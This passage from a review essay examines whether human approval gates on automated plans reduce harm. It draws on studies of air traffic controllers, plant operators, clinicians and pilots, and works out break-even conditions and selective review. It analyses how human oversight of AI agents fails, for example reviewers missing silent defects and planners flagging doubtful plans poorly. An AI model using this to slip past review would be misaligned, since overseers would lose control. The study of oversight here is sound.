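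Both tests concerned warnings and short instructions. A study that Olson cites comes closer to reviewing a whole plan. Pilots worked with a computer that suggested routes around bad weather, and they often followed a risky suggestion when the computer had not accounted for where the storm was heading. The plan was internally sound but left something out. The equivalent in the chemical plant would be a recovery plan that doesn't account for a leak. An operator who checked only the plan's steps would find nothing wrong.

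### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

False rejection is harder to study because people can often disagree about whether a plan was good. Hilburn, Westin and Borst (2014), in *Will Controllers Accept a Machine That Thinks Like They Think?*, avoided part of this problem by having air traffic controllers judge their own earlier work. Westin's thesis on the same project, *Strategic Conformance* (2017), gives the details.

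Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland took part, three of them near the end of their training. In the first week, they worked through two-minute traffic scenarios by hand. Each scenario contained one pair of aircraft on course to come too close, and the controllers could turn an aircraft or change its speed. The researchers rotated the scenarios and renamed the waypoints, so that the same problem came back several times without the controllers recognising it.

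Three weeks later, the controllers faced the scenarios again with what they thought was an automated adviser. It actually replayed recorded solutions to the same conflicts. Half were the controller's own, and half were a colleague's different but workable ones. The controller had 15 seconds to accept or reject each suggestion.

| | Own solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
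| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |

The controllers rejected 64 of 256 replays of their own solutions. They reported afterwards that they hadn't recognised them.

Every rejection in this experiment was false by the strict definition, because every suggestion would have kept the aircraft apart. It would be unfair to call them all mistakes, though, because they reflected controllers' preferences as well as their judgement. Controllers were told that a suggestion would always solve the conflict, though perhaps not in the best way, and were encouraged to find solutions they preferred. They could replace a rejected suggestion within seconds. A plant operator who rejects a sound plan three minutes before an interlock trips has much less freedom to find another.

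One possible explanation is that controllers change their minds. Westin later analysed how they had solved repeated conflicts by hand, and found that they were consistent on broad choices, such as whether to send one aircraft in front of or behind the other, but not on details such as whether to turn left or right and by how many degrees. Controllers also disagreed with each other about how to solve the same conflict. If a planner specifies every detail, a reviewer has more to dislike, even where the details hardly matter.

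Prejudice against machines is another possible explanation, but the evidence for it is weak. In a small follow-up, five experienced controllers received advice labelled as coming from either a colleague or automation. They leaned towards the human adviser in questionnaires, but showed no such preference when accepting or rejecting the advice.

Workload had a clearer effect on the controllers, who accepted 74.6% of the suggestions in heavy traffic and 57.0% in light traffic. Westin suggests that under time pressure they didn't fully evaluate what they were accepting. If so, the busier controllers made fewer false rejections only because they checked less, and they would also have accepted more bad advice. The experiment can't confirm this because it contained no bad advice, which is the opposite of the gap in Olson and Sarter's experiment.

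The study also included an approval gate and a veto window, but the researchers found no difference between the two and combined the results. The controllers nearly always answered within the 15 seconds, so it seldom mattered what the system would have done without an answer.

The project originally aimed to make advice more acceptable by matching it to each controller's style. In a later study, Hilburn, Cocchioni and Bonelli tested a machine-learning adviser with 34 controllers. The degree of personalisation again affected how they received the advice, and it also affected how well they resolved conflicts. At an approval gate, matching the operator's habits should reduce false rejections, but Westin warns that it can raise acceptance and trust regardless of how well the system performs. Bad plans in the operator's preferred style might therefore be the hardest to catch.

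### Is it easier to catch the error later?

If people are poor at judging proposals, one alternative is to let the system act and have people step in when something goes wrong. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods (1999) explored this for a proposed future in which aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would intervene only in exceptional cases.

Researchers gathered four air traffic controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher around a mock radar display and gave them the rules of the future system. In the simulated problem, an aircraft near two crossing streams of traffic lost its radio just after reporting the start of a climb, and its altitude reports stopped too. The group had to decide whether to take control of the other aircraft and, if so, when, how many and how firmly.

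One controller proposed taking over all the incoming traffic, but the others objected that the workload would be impossible. Taking over only the nearest few aircraft would leave aircraft under different kinds of control in the same airspace, which could make matters worse. Warning everybody was of little use because nobody knew where the silent aircraft was going. The group reached no consensus and was unsure by the end whether it needed to do anything.

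Dekker and Woods describe deciding when to intervene as a double bind. Early on, there is too little evidence to justify intervening, and an early intervention has to cover many aircraft because nobody knows which ones the problem will affect. By the time the evidence is good, there may be little the controller can usefully do. They doubt that training could remove the dilemma. An automatic alarm doesn't remove it either, because somebody has to set its threshold, and it will tend to go off too early or too late.

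The study was exploratory, with static displays and no time limit, so it can show what makes the decision difficult but not how often people get it wrong. Time pressure would presumably make the decision harder.

In *Shadow operator*, Yang, Shao and colleagues (2023) measured how quickly operators took over from a faulty control algorithm at an air-separation plant, which makes oxygen and nitrogen by distilling very cold air. The researchers trained two novice operators on a simulator, then had them supervise the algorithm as it changed the plant's oxygen output. In three tasks, the researchers made the algorithm take wrong decisions, and the operators had to notice and take over. The fastest takeover came 114 seconds after the algorithm's first wrong decision.

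Yang and colleagues attribute the lag to the plant, where the effects of a wrong decision take a while to appear. This algorithm issues new commands every 30 seconds, so it would issue at least three more rounds before even the fastest takeover. The 114-second figure is only illustrative because it comes from two novices doing three tasks, and experts might do better.

Operators at the same company's real plant had previously taken over from the algorithm too late. An engineer had recalibrated an instrument incorrectly, so it read about 2.6% too low, and the algorithm responded to the false reading. The operators on duty didn't realize that its actions were abnormal and switched it off only when an alarm sounded. Their manual control was then slow and inefficient, and the disturbance grew past the second safety limit. The episode lasted six hours and affected steel production downstream.

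An approval gate alone probably would not have prevented this. The algorithm's commands suited the readings it had, and an operator looking at the same readings would have found the commands reasonable. To catch the problem, a reviewer would have needed a second measurement or information from the engineer. An operator doing this job by hand also makes 80 to 100 adjustments in 20 minutes, so approving each one would not be feasible.

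Even so, an operator who rejects a wrong plan before it is carried out doesn't have to take over a system already in trouble. Olson gives an extreme example of such a takeover, in which a Boeing 747 lost an engine while cruising off San Francisco. The autopilot used more and more force to keep the wings level, and the crew couldn't easily see that it was doing so. When they switched it off, the aircraft fell 30,000 feet before they regained control.

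Dekker and Woods recommend that automation show when it needs increasing control effort to stay on target, well before it reaches an alarm threshold. This would also help an operator at an approval gate. If the display shows that the reflux controller has been raising its demand for ten minutes without effect, the operator has some independent evidence about the fault when the plan arrives.

### Showing reasons, uncertainty and consequences

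Most attempts to improve review start with the display. The 2026 study *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* shows how well this can work. Controllers watched two software agents, Hawk and Falcon, direct simulated traffic while the screen marked which other aircraft each agent considered relevant. In one case, Hawk was guarding against a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one. The controllers pointed out that the gap was closing at only 12 knots, so the slower aircraft didn't really matter. They could see both that the agent was too cautious and why.

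The evidence comes from controllers thinking aloud, so there are no error rates, decision times or workload scores. Still, the display was useful because it showed a specific belief that an expert could check against the traffic. A fluent explanation in general terms would give the expert much less to test.

Experiments that measured performance have had more mixed results. In 2016, Joseph Mercado and colleagues had 30 young adults, who were not professional operators, choose between two plans for sending uncrewed vehicles to defend a military base. Software recommended one of the plans but was sometimes wrong. When the display added the software's reasoning, and then its uncertainty, participants became better at both accepting good recommendations and rejecting bad ones. Decision time and workload did not increase. Since both improved, the added information seems to have helped participants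 tell good recommendations from bad ones, and not just made them more suspicious.

Shayne Loft and colleagues got a less encouraging result with a similar task, in which non-professional participants had to pick the best uncrewed vehicle for each mission. They could check the software's advice with a calculator, but checking carried a small penalty. Showing participants more about the reasons for the advice did not improve accuracy or change workload. It did make them check less often and removed the extra time they otherwise spent on high-risk decisions.

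The display let participants reach the same accuracy with less effort, but it partly replaced an independent check. Whether that is an improvement depends on the software. If the explanation and the advice rely on the same bad sensor, only the calculator could reveal the problem. Raising the penalty for a wrong choice worked better in this experiment. Participants verified more and rejected more of the incorrect advice, although they also reported a higher workload.

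Explanations can even make people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested people recruited online on tasks such as judging the tone of reviews and answering law-school admission questions. People accepted the AI's recommendation more often when it came with an explanation, whether or not the recommendation was correct. In signal detection terms, explanations lowered the threshold for accepting a recommendation but did not improve people's ability to tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

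Showing operators the automation's uncertainty has stronger support, from a study of professionals. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter gave 30 instructor pilots a computer aid for handling ice on the aircraft, which can make it stall. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The others saw its confidence rise and fall during each of 28 simulated approaches. The second group had fewer stalls and was more likely to reverse a first response that wasn't working. A reviewer can't tell from an overall figure such as "90% reliable" which plans are likely to be wrong, but a confidence reading for each plan gives at least a hint. The reading has to be accurate to help, and it would do harm if the planner reported high confidence in a bad plan.

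### Information without a recommendation

A display can also help the operator understand the situation without recommending an action. Sarter and Beth Schroeder compared the two kinds of display in 2001 with 27 pilots flying approaches in icing conditions. One group had no aid, one had a display that showed where the ice was, and one had a display that said what to do. Both aids improved performance when they were accurate. When the aids were wrong, pilots who had them did worse than those with no aid, and pilots whose display gave commands did worst.

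*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) studied the same question in emergency medicine. Its 35 participants, all medical professionals, each reviewed 12 patient descriptions: three without AI, three with information supposedly compiled by an AI, and six with information and a recommendation. The researchers wrote the AI's output themselves to set its accuracy at 75%, and told participants only that the AI could occasionally make mistakes. Participants made correct decisions more often with information and recommendations than without AI. Recommendations can therefore help overall even when many are wrong, as long as reviewers can reject some of the bad ones. Greater accuracy came with slower decisions, and participants were sharply divided about whether they wanted recommendations.

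An approval gate always gives the operator a recommendation, because the plan is one. But the screen could show the evidence first and the plan a little later. The Dutch grid operators already do something similar when they look for overloads before opening the software's strategies.

### Making reviewers judge first

Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this idea in 2021. They asked 199 non-professionals recruited online to make meals healthier by swapping an ingredient, with help from a simulated AI that was right three times out of four. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others first had to make their own choice, wait, or click to request them.

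These three obstacles, which the researchers call cognitive forcing, reduced how often people followed the AI when it was wrong, compared with showing only an explanation. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. A control room could therefore see good results in a trial and later drop the method because operators find it irritating.

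The method can also increase false rejection. In 2022, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who had to record a provisional reading first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. They seem to have been defending the readings they had already recorded.

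Taken with Buçinca's result, this suggests that judging first mainly makes operators less likely to follow the machine's answer. That helps if the operators are good at the task or the planner is poor, and hurts if the planner is usually right and the operators are not. In the softer version suggested earlier, operators only form an expectation before opening the plan. This would give them something to check the plan against without a plan of their own to defend, though no experiment here has tested it.

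Any such step also takes time. If an operator with 206 seconds to save the distillation column spent 30 of them on a first judgement, the share of late reviews would rise from about 15% to about 20%, given the review times assumed earlier. For a fault that leaves an hour to respond, the delay is negligible.

### Trials in simulated control rooms

Few experiments have tested AI support in a setting like a plant control room. In the largest, *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), 92 participants ran a simulated formaldehyde plant. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, with an average age of 25, and some were staff who knew the process.

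The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 23 and gave each successive group one more kind of support. The first group had an ordinary alarm system, and the second had one that filtered out less important alarms. The third also had procedures on the screen instead of on paper, and the fourth had all of this plus an AI decision aid. Comparing the fourth group with the third therefore isolates the effect of the AI.

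Each participant dealt with a failed pressure controller, a failed nitrogen supply and a failed temperature controller. The last was the hardest because it set off a flood of alarms, and participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes until a field crew could fix the cause. The researchers recorded how quickly and accurately participants responded and ranked the outcomes from a safe plant to an imploded tank or an overheated reactor.

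In 2024, Ammar Abbas and colleagues reported on 47 participants in what appears to be part of the same programme. AI support lowered perceived workload and improved participants' awareness of the situation. These are benefits for junior operators, but the scenarios did not test whether operators would reject a bad recommendation, as an approval gate requires, because all three faults were in the plant and not in the advice. Workload could fall because operators review recommendations better or because they review them less.

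Amazu and colleagues mainly looked for signs of trouble in data that a control system already records, such as how fast an operator reacts, which displays and procedures they open and how they handle alarms. They found that some of these measures help predict whether the operator will succeed. At a gate, similar records could show when an operator approved a plan without opening a single trend. These records would be better evidence than the approval log alone, although an operator can open a trend without looking at it.

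Practice with the software may also help. In Yang and colleagues' study, one of the two novices trained with the algorithm, which demonstrated the task, shared the controls, gave advice and took over on request. The other learned from the plant's best human operator. The novice trained by the algorithm took over sooner when it later went wrong, presumably because they knew how it normally behaved. With one person in each condition, the difference could easily be due to the individuals, but the idea is plausible. Olson and Sarter's pilots missed conflicts partly because they couldn't form good expectations of what the automation would do.

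### How long does a remedy last?

Nearly all of these experiments lasted no more than a few sessions, while a control room would use a display or a forcing step for years. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people. Only 51 dealt with changes in people's behaviour as they keep using the algorithm.

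They separate the effects that a trial ought to measure. The immediate effect, δ, is the change in outcomes when someone uses the help for the first time. The habituation effect, Δ, is the difference between someone who has used it all along and someone using it for the first time at that same moment. The overall effect, τ, is the sum of the two:

τ = δ + Δ.

Suppose a new display initially raises the share of correct decisions by 10 percentage points, but habituation later removes 8 of them. A one-day experiment would measure a 10-point gain even though the plant would end up with only 2. The gain can also grow over time if operators gradually learn when to trust the planner.

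A fourth measure, the skilling effect, compares people who have just lost the help with people who never had it. It would show whether reviewing plans had made operators better or worse at working without them.

Wang and Baiocchi propose estimating all of these by randomly assigning people to groups that always have the help, never have it, start at different times or stop at different times. A common alternative is to switch the help on and off at random for each decision, but this can bias the estimates because people carry habits from one decision to the next. Using Wang and Baiocchi's design to study an approval gate would require deliberately giving every group both good and bad plans throughout the trial. A control room has few operators, so several plants would probably have to pool their operators.

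## Under what conditions should a gate reduce expected harm?

A gate is worth having if the harm it prevents exceeds the benefit it blocks plus the cost of running it. That depends on how often plans are bad and how well the operator judges them.

Suppose a share p of the plans that reach the operator are harmful. The operator rejects a harmful plan with probability h and a sound one with probability f. Stopping a harmful plan avoids a harm B, and stopping a sound one loses a benefit G. Each review also costs D on average, in labour and delay. Compared with direct execution, the gate lowers expected harm if

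p·h·B > (1 − p)·f·G + D.

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) used the same kind of reasoning in *Human versus automation in responding to failures* to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures. Their criterion combines each one's rates of misses and false alarms with the consequences of those errors and the prior probability of a failure.

Take h = 0.6, B = 100, f = 0.1, G = 20 and D = 0.5. These values are invented, but if one unit is $1,000, G matches the $20,000 that Vyas and Mercangöz assume for a shutdown. Solving for p gives the break-even share of harmful plans:

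p = (f·G + D)/(h·B + f·G) = 2.5/62 ≈ 4%.

If fewer than about one plan in 25 is harmful, this gate does more harm than good. At break-even, about four-fifths of the harm it causes comes from stopping sound plans.

| Change to the example | Break-even share |
|---|---|
| None | 4.0% |
| h falls to 0.3, or B to 50 | 7.8% |
| h rises to 0.9, or B to 150 | 2.7% |
| f falls to 0.05, or G to 10 | 2.5% |
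| f rises to 0.2, or G to 40 | 7.0% |
| D rises to 1 | 4.8% |
| D rises to 5 | 11.3% |

Because h and B appear only as a product, halving the operator's catch rate has the same effect as halving the harm at stake. An h of 0.6 may be too high. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors and objected to 10% of correct ratings. Those rates would put break-even at 5.4%. If operators caught only 5% of harmful plans, as testers of a coding agent did late in their sessions, break-even would be 36%.

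The condition also gives different results for the cautious and trusting reviewers described earlier, although they were almost equally skilled. When 3% of plans are harmful, the gate roughly breaks even with the trusting reviewer and loses about two units per plan with the cautious one. Late answers have a similar effect to extra caution. If 15% of requests expire unanswered, the gate stops more harmful and harmless plans, and the break-even share of harmful plans rises to about 7%.

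### What happens after a rejection

B and G depend on what the operator does after rejecting a plan. Suppose a harmful plan causes 120 units of harm, a shutdown causes 20 and a sound plan causes none. If the operator rejects a plan and does nothing more, the plant shuts down, which gives the B of 100 and G of 20 used above. If the operator always follows a rejection with a correct manual action, B rises to 120 and G falls to zero. Break-even is then 0.5/72, or 0.7%. If the manual action works half the time, break-even is 2.2%.

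That calculation favors the operator because it assumes that the manual action is equally likely to work whether the operator rejected a sound plan or a flawed one. An operator who rejects a sound plan has probably misread the fault, and so is less likely to find a good alternative than one who has spotted a real error.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who redoes the task whenever they detect an AI error. In their example, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. If the worker caught 60% of the AI's errors, the pair would succeed about 81% of the time, more than either alone. However, the model leaves out false rejections and assumes that the AI's answer doesn't influence the second attempt, which may not be true of an operator who has just spent three minutes reading a wrong diagnosis.

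Rejecting a plan may save very little if the operator does nothing else. In the leaking-drum example, stopping the bad plan would have gained only 23 minutes of production unless the operator used that time to deal with the leak.

### Irreversible harm

Irreversible harm strengthens the case for a gate mainly by raising B. If B is 1,000, the gate breaks even when about one plan in 240 is harmful. If B is only 10 because the operator can quickly undo most of the damage, the gate breaks even when 31% of plans are harmful. Irreversibility also makes a wrong approval harder to correct than a wrong stop, because an operator can often approve a wrongly stopped plan a few minutes later but can't recall gas that has left the reactor.

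The case for a gate is weaker when waiting can also do permanent damage. With B and G both at 1,000, break-even is 14%, compared with 4% in the original example. A good protective system also weakens the case, because it lowers B.

### Why operators may catch less when bad plans are rare

Improving the planner lowers p, but it can lower h as well. Part of the reason is statistical. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use a standard formula from signal detection theory for the best decision threshold. Applied to plans, it tells the operator to reject a plan only if the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a harmful plan as from a sound one, where

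β = ((1 − p)/p)·(G/B).

As p falls, β rises, so the operator should demand stronger evidence because most plans that look suspicious are sound. The table applies this to an operator with a d′ of about 1.5, the skill implied by h = 0.6 and f = 0.1.

| Harmful plans | Best h | Best f | Net gain per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 27% | 11.6 |
| 10% | 65% | 12% | 3.7 |
| 5% | 46% | 5% | 0.8 |
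| 1% | 12% | 0.3% | −0.4 |

When 1% of plans are harmful, an operator who sets the best threshold for their skill will still approve 88% of the harmful ones, and the gate won't reduce expected harm. With that threshold, the gate starts to reduce expected harm when about 3% of plans are harmful, only slightly below the 4% needed without the adjustment.

A human gate that would clearly be worthwhile on its own could do net harm in a plant that first checks plans automatically. If 10% of plans are harmful and an automated validator removes four-fifths of those, only about 2% of the remaining plans are harmful. Those harmful plans are probably also harder to spot than the ones the validator removed.

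Effort is another reason. According to Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, a perfectly rational person accepts an AI's answer whenever

P(AI right) ≥ P(human right) − effort/stakes.

The stakes here are what the operator personally gains by being right instead of wrong, which may be much less than what the plant gains. If working out an answer takes effort worth a tenth of those stakes, an operator who would be right 95% of the time will accept the answer of an AI that is right 85% of the time.

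Huang and colleagues reach a similar result for checking. As the AI's error rate falls, the benefit of checking falls in proportion, but the effort doesn't. By their formula, with their example values, a worker of middling ability catches about 40% of errors when the AI succeeds 65% of the time and 21% when it succeeds 80% of the time. The worker stops checking once the AI's success rate reaches 87.5%. They also find that a better AI can leave the employer worse off with some workers, because those workers delegate too much.

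Attention may decline as well. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research in which people detect a signal less well the rarer it is and the longer they watch. The research concerns continuous monitoring, so it may overstate the problem at a gate, where the operator at least knows from the request when to look.

Holstein and colleagues tried to restore the incentive to think in an experiment where 180 people classified distorted images with an AI's advice. One group could earn a bonus for classifying an image themselves, but only when the AI had low confidence. This reduced overreliance on the AI and improved the results. A flat bonus on every image led people to focus on the reward instead. A plant that paid operators for each rejection would presumably get more false rejections.

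### A reviewer who sees only the system's evidence

Douer and Meyer's calculations assume that the human and the automation observe different things and make independent errors. In that case their combined skill can reach at most

d′ = √(d′human² + d′automation²).

Two judges who each have a d′ of 1.5 could together reach 2.1. An operator who relies on the planner's own readings adds less, because the same measurement errors affect both judgments.

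A third option, besides using a gate or executing plans directly, is to refuse every plan and leave the planner switched off. In the original example, the gate is the best of the three only when between 4% and about 30% of plans are harmful. Below that range, direct execution is better. Above it, so many harmful plans get past the operator that refusing everything is better.

If half of the harmful plans come from a faulty reading that the operator also relies on, and the operator rejects those plans no more often than sound ones, h falls from 0.6 to 0.35. The gate is then the best choice only when between 7% and 21% of plans are harmful. If all the harmful plans have this cause, h equals f. The gate then beats direct execution only above 21%, but refusing every plan beats the gate above 16%. A gate is therefore never the best option if the operator can't tell harmful plans from sound ones,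 whatever share of plans is harmful.

More effort doesn't necessarily solve this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident but missed defects that produced no visible failure. They ran generic checks instead of gathering evidence that could have revealed a fault. For the failed pump, that evidence might be an independent flow reading or a call to the workshop.

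### How much of the outcome does the human decide?

Douer and Meyer mainly wanted to measure how responsible a person is for an outcome when automation shares the decision. By responsibility they mean causal influence, which can differ from the person's assigned duties or legal blame. Their example is a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, where the operator either has to authorise each attack (in the loop) or can abort it (on the loop).

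They define responsibility as

Resp = H(Z|Y)/H(Z).

The operator's responsibility is the ratio H(Z|Y)/H(Z), where Z is the final action, Y is the automation's classification, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The ratio is the share of the uncertainty about the action that remains once the classification is known. If the operator always follows the automation, no uncertainty remains and the responsibility is zero. If the automation recommends acting half the time and the operator follows 97% of its recommendations, whether they are to act or not, the responsibility is 19%.

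In Douer and Meyer's model, a rational operator's responsibility falls as the automation becomes better than the operator. It drops below 20% when the automation's d′ is more than twice the operator's, and is close to zero when it is more than three times as large. Responsibility is higher if the two value the outcomes very differently, because the operator then has a reason to overrule a more accurate machine. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply requiring a human in the loop can be misleading, and that people contribute most when they have independent information or choose actions better.

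The measure doesn't show whether the operator's influence is useful. An operator who decides by tossing a coin scores 100%, because their decisions can't be predicted from the automation's advice. A plant would also need the expected-harm condition to distinguish useful influence from random interference.

In the model, authorising and aborting give the operator equal responsibility. The same information reaches the operator, who makes the same choice, and only the need to act differs. But the model ignores time, so the operator always answers. If a request goes unanswered, refusing the plan is the better default when p·B > (1 − p)·G, which means

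p > G/(B + G).

In the original example, refusing becomes the better default at 17%, so between 4% and 17% the plant should ask the operator but go ahead if nobody answers. With B at 1,000, that threshold is 2%. This supports a veto window for starting a spare pump and a gate for venting gas.

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, found a similar trade-off for a car that detects that its driver has failed to brake. Automatic braking prevents more accidents than a warning because it doesn't depend on the driver's response. False alarms are equally likely in both designs, but unnecessary braking can cause a rear-end collision, while an unnecessary warning is mostly a nuisance.

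### Sending only some plans to the operator

So far p has been an average over all plans. If the system can estimate the chance that a particular plan is harmful, the same arithmetic gives a rule for each plan. In the example, the system should execute plans with an estimated chance below 4%, ask the operator about those between 4% and 30%, and discard or rework the rest.

Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, derived a rule for when LookOut, a program that read emails and offered to schedule meetings, should ask the user before acting. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted an appointment, then did nothing, asked or went ahead, depending on which had the highest expected utility. The thresholds between these choices depended on how bad each outcome would be. For example, an unwanted action was worse when the user was concentrating on something else,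 so the program needed to be more certain before acting.

The thresholds for plans should likewise vary with the action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching human intervention to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and relaxing approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability. The condition supports relaxing them only if the harm is moderate. For an action with a B of 1,000, an agent would need a record of fewer than one harmful plan in 240.

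A good record can also go out of date quickly. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) studied records of coding agents and of agents on other multi-step tasks. Models that included an agent's recent error history predicted its later errors better than matching models without it. The analysis was exploratory, and they tested their rule for when a human should take over only on synthetic data. Still, it seems sensible to bring back the gate after a mistake, even for a planner whose average p is below break-even.

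A gate can also select which parts of a plan need a person. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of selection in scientific peer review, divided into ten aspects such as novelty and clarity. An AI assessed every aspect, and the study examined which ones to send to a human as well. In the study's linear model, the value of asking a human about an aspect depends on how much of the human's judgement the AI's assessment fails to predict, and on how much that unpredicted part matters to the final score. Across 3,408 papers, asking about three aspects predicted the score almost as well as asking about all ten.

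The human judgements in that test came from a language model that was given existing reviews, so Tan and colleagues expect lower accuracy in real use. The principle still suits a control room well because it would direct the operator's attention to facts the software can't access, such as recent maintenance.

Asking a person for approval takes time, and a rigid deadline for the reply can produce bad decisions. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes both problems in software assistants that helped a research group run its meetings. An early version waited indefinitely for its user to reply while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then let it decide alone after five minutes, and one assistant wrongly cancelled the group's weekly meeting at that deadline. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each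 time.

They planned a sequence of steps in advance, weighing the quality of each possible decision against the harm caused by waiting for it. For example, the system might ask the user, postpone the meeting once to allow more time for a reply, ask again and only then act. A plant's control system could similarly make a small, reversible cut in the feed while the operator considers a more drastic plan.

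### When the system misjudges its own uncertainty

Selective review works only if the harmful plans are among those the system sends to the operator. Suppose 50 of 1,000 plans are harmful and the other values are the same as in the original example. The table compares reviewing all 1,000 plans with reviewing only the 200 that the system flags as doubtful.

| Arrangement | Harmful plans reviewed | Harmful plans stopped | Sound plans stopped | Net gain |
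|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review all 1,000 | 50 | 30 | 95 | 600 |
| Review 200, good flags | 40 | 24 | 16 | 1,980 |
| Review 200, flags no better than chance | 10 | 6 | 19 | 120 |

If the flags are accurate, selective review stops slightly fewer harmful plans than reviewing every plan, but it also stops far fewer sound ones, so the gain more than triples. If the flags are no better than chance, most of the gain disappears and 40 harmful plans run without review. The operators can't tell this from the requests on their screens, because unflagged plans never appear there.

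Planners with similar accuracy can differ in how well they flag doubtful answers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%, presumably because the second was better at identifying its doubtful answers. The aerospace engineer Amy Pritchett, quoted in Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*, argues that most autonomous systems can't recognise their limits and call for help.

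When a planner's confidence rests on the same evidence as its plan, a faulty sensor can make it both wrong and confident, so its worst plans may skip review. Some triggers for review should therefore not depend on the planner's confidence. Separate software can check whether an action is irreversible, whether two independent instruments disagree, and whether the planner has recently made a mistake.

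The operator can also review some of the plans that the system didn't flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for the US food-assistance programme, comparing review of AI-flagged cases alone with review of flagged cases plus ordinary review. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the target error rate with flagged cases alone, and 25 with the combination. When it flagged all of those errors but still missed the types it couldn't detect, the numbers were 21 and 27.

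## Does human approval do better than direct execution in aviation and medicine?

Very few studies have directly compared human approval with direct execution. A fair test would use the same planner and the same cases, requiring an operator's approval for each plan in one group and carrying plans out at once in the other. Everything else should match, including the operators' training and their power to step in once an action is running. Events have to continue as normal during the review so that the test includes the effects of delay, the main drawback of requiring approval. Some of the plans also have to be bad, at a realistic rate, because the main benefit of approval is catching them.

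Researchers more often compare a machine with a person who works without it, which doesn't show how well the machine would do if a person had to approve its commands. For example, suppose a machine keeps blood pressure in range 95% of the time and a nurse working alone does so 80% of the time. If the nurse approved the machine's commands, the figure could rise to 97% because the nurse catches its rare errors, or fall to 85% because approvals come late.

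Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of algorithm assistance, 149 of them medical. They point out that in medical trials the advice goes to the doctor but the outcome is the patient's. A trial may therefore find no benefit because the software gave good advice in an unhelpful way. Wang and Baiocchi also note that researchers can run the algorithm in the group that doesn't see its output and record what it would have recommended. A trial of an approval gate could similarly log every rejected plan and later simulate what each one would have done.

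Fair tests that measure harm also have to be large. Suppose direct execution causes harm in 3% of cases and human approval would reduce that to 2%. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs about 3,800 cases in each group. A plant that produced one plan a day would take 21 years to supply both groups. This is probably why most of the evidence comes from simulations, from field records without a control group, or from trials that measure something more frequent than harm.

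### How pilots respond to collision warnings

Airliners carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders and estimates when they will be closest. It first alerts the pilots to the other aircraft. If the danger remains, it issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction such as "climb", "descend" or "level off". This typically happens 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft are closest. If both aircraft have TCAS, their systems coordinate so that one goes up and the other down. The design assumes that the pilot begins the manoeuvre within five seconds. The software reassesses the situation every second and can strengthen, weaken or reverse the instruction.

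This is advice only in the terms used earlier, because the pilot flies the manoeuvre by hand. But aviation authorities don't want pilots to review the advice. In July 2002 a Russian airliner and a cargo jet collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people. TCAS had instructed the airliner to climb, but its crew followed a controller's order to descend. Airbus' *Preventing mid-air collisions with smart automation* (2023) reports that crews had reacted inconsistently because they had no clear common procedure, and that the authorities then decided TCAS should take precedence over the controller. Pilots must now follow an advisory at once unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They have no reliable way to tell in flight whether an advisory is false or unnecessary.

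Many pilots still don't follow TCAS resolution advisories correctly. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection, and serviceability*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) used a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace. The data covered more than nine million flight hours and included 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. The researchers left out advisories that only limit vertical speed, since the radar messages don't give the limit, and judged the rest by two methods. The strict method is based on whether the aircraft had reached the required vertical speed. The lenient one allows for five seconds of reaction time and for the time an aircraft needs to change direction.

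| Response | Strict, after 8 seconds | Strict, after 12 seconds | Lenient, after 8 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 55% |
| Too weak, or none | 24% | 17% | 40% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 17% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 11% | 4% |

Most of the crews in the 34% that went in the opposite direction were late rather than defiant. Typically, the aircraft is climbing or descending at more than 2,000 feet a minute when the system instructs it to level off. If the pilot is slow to react, the aircraft is still going the wrong way eight seconds later. Even so, only 55% of responses were correct by the lenient method. Airline crews did better than business-jet crews, at 59% against 40%.

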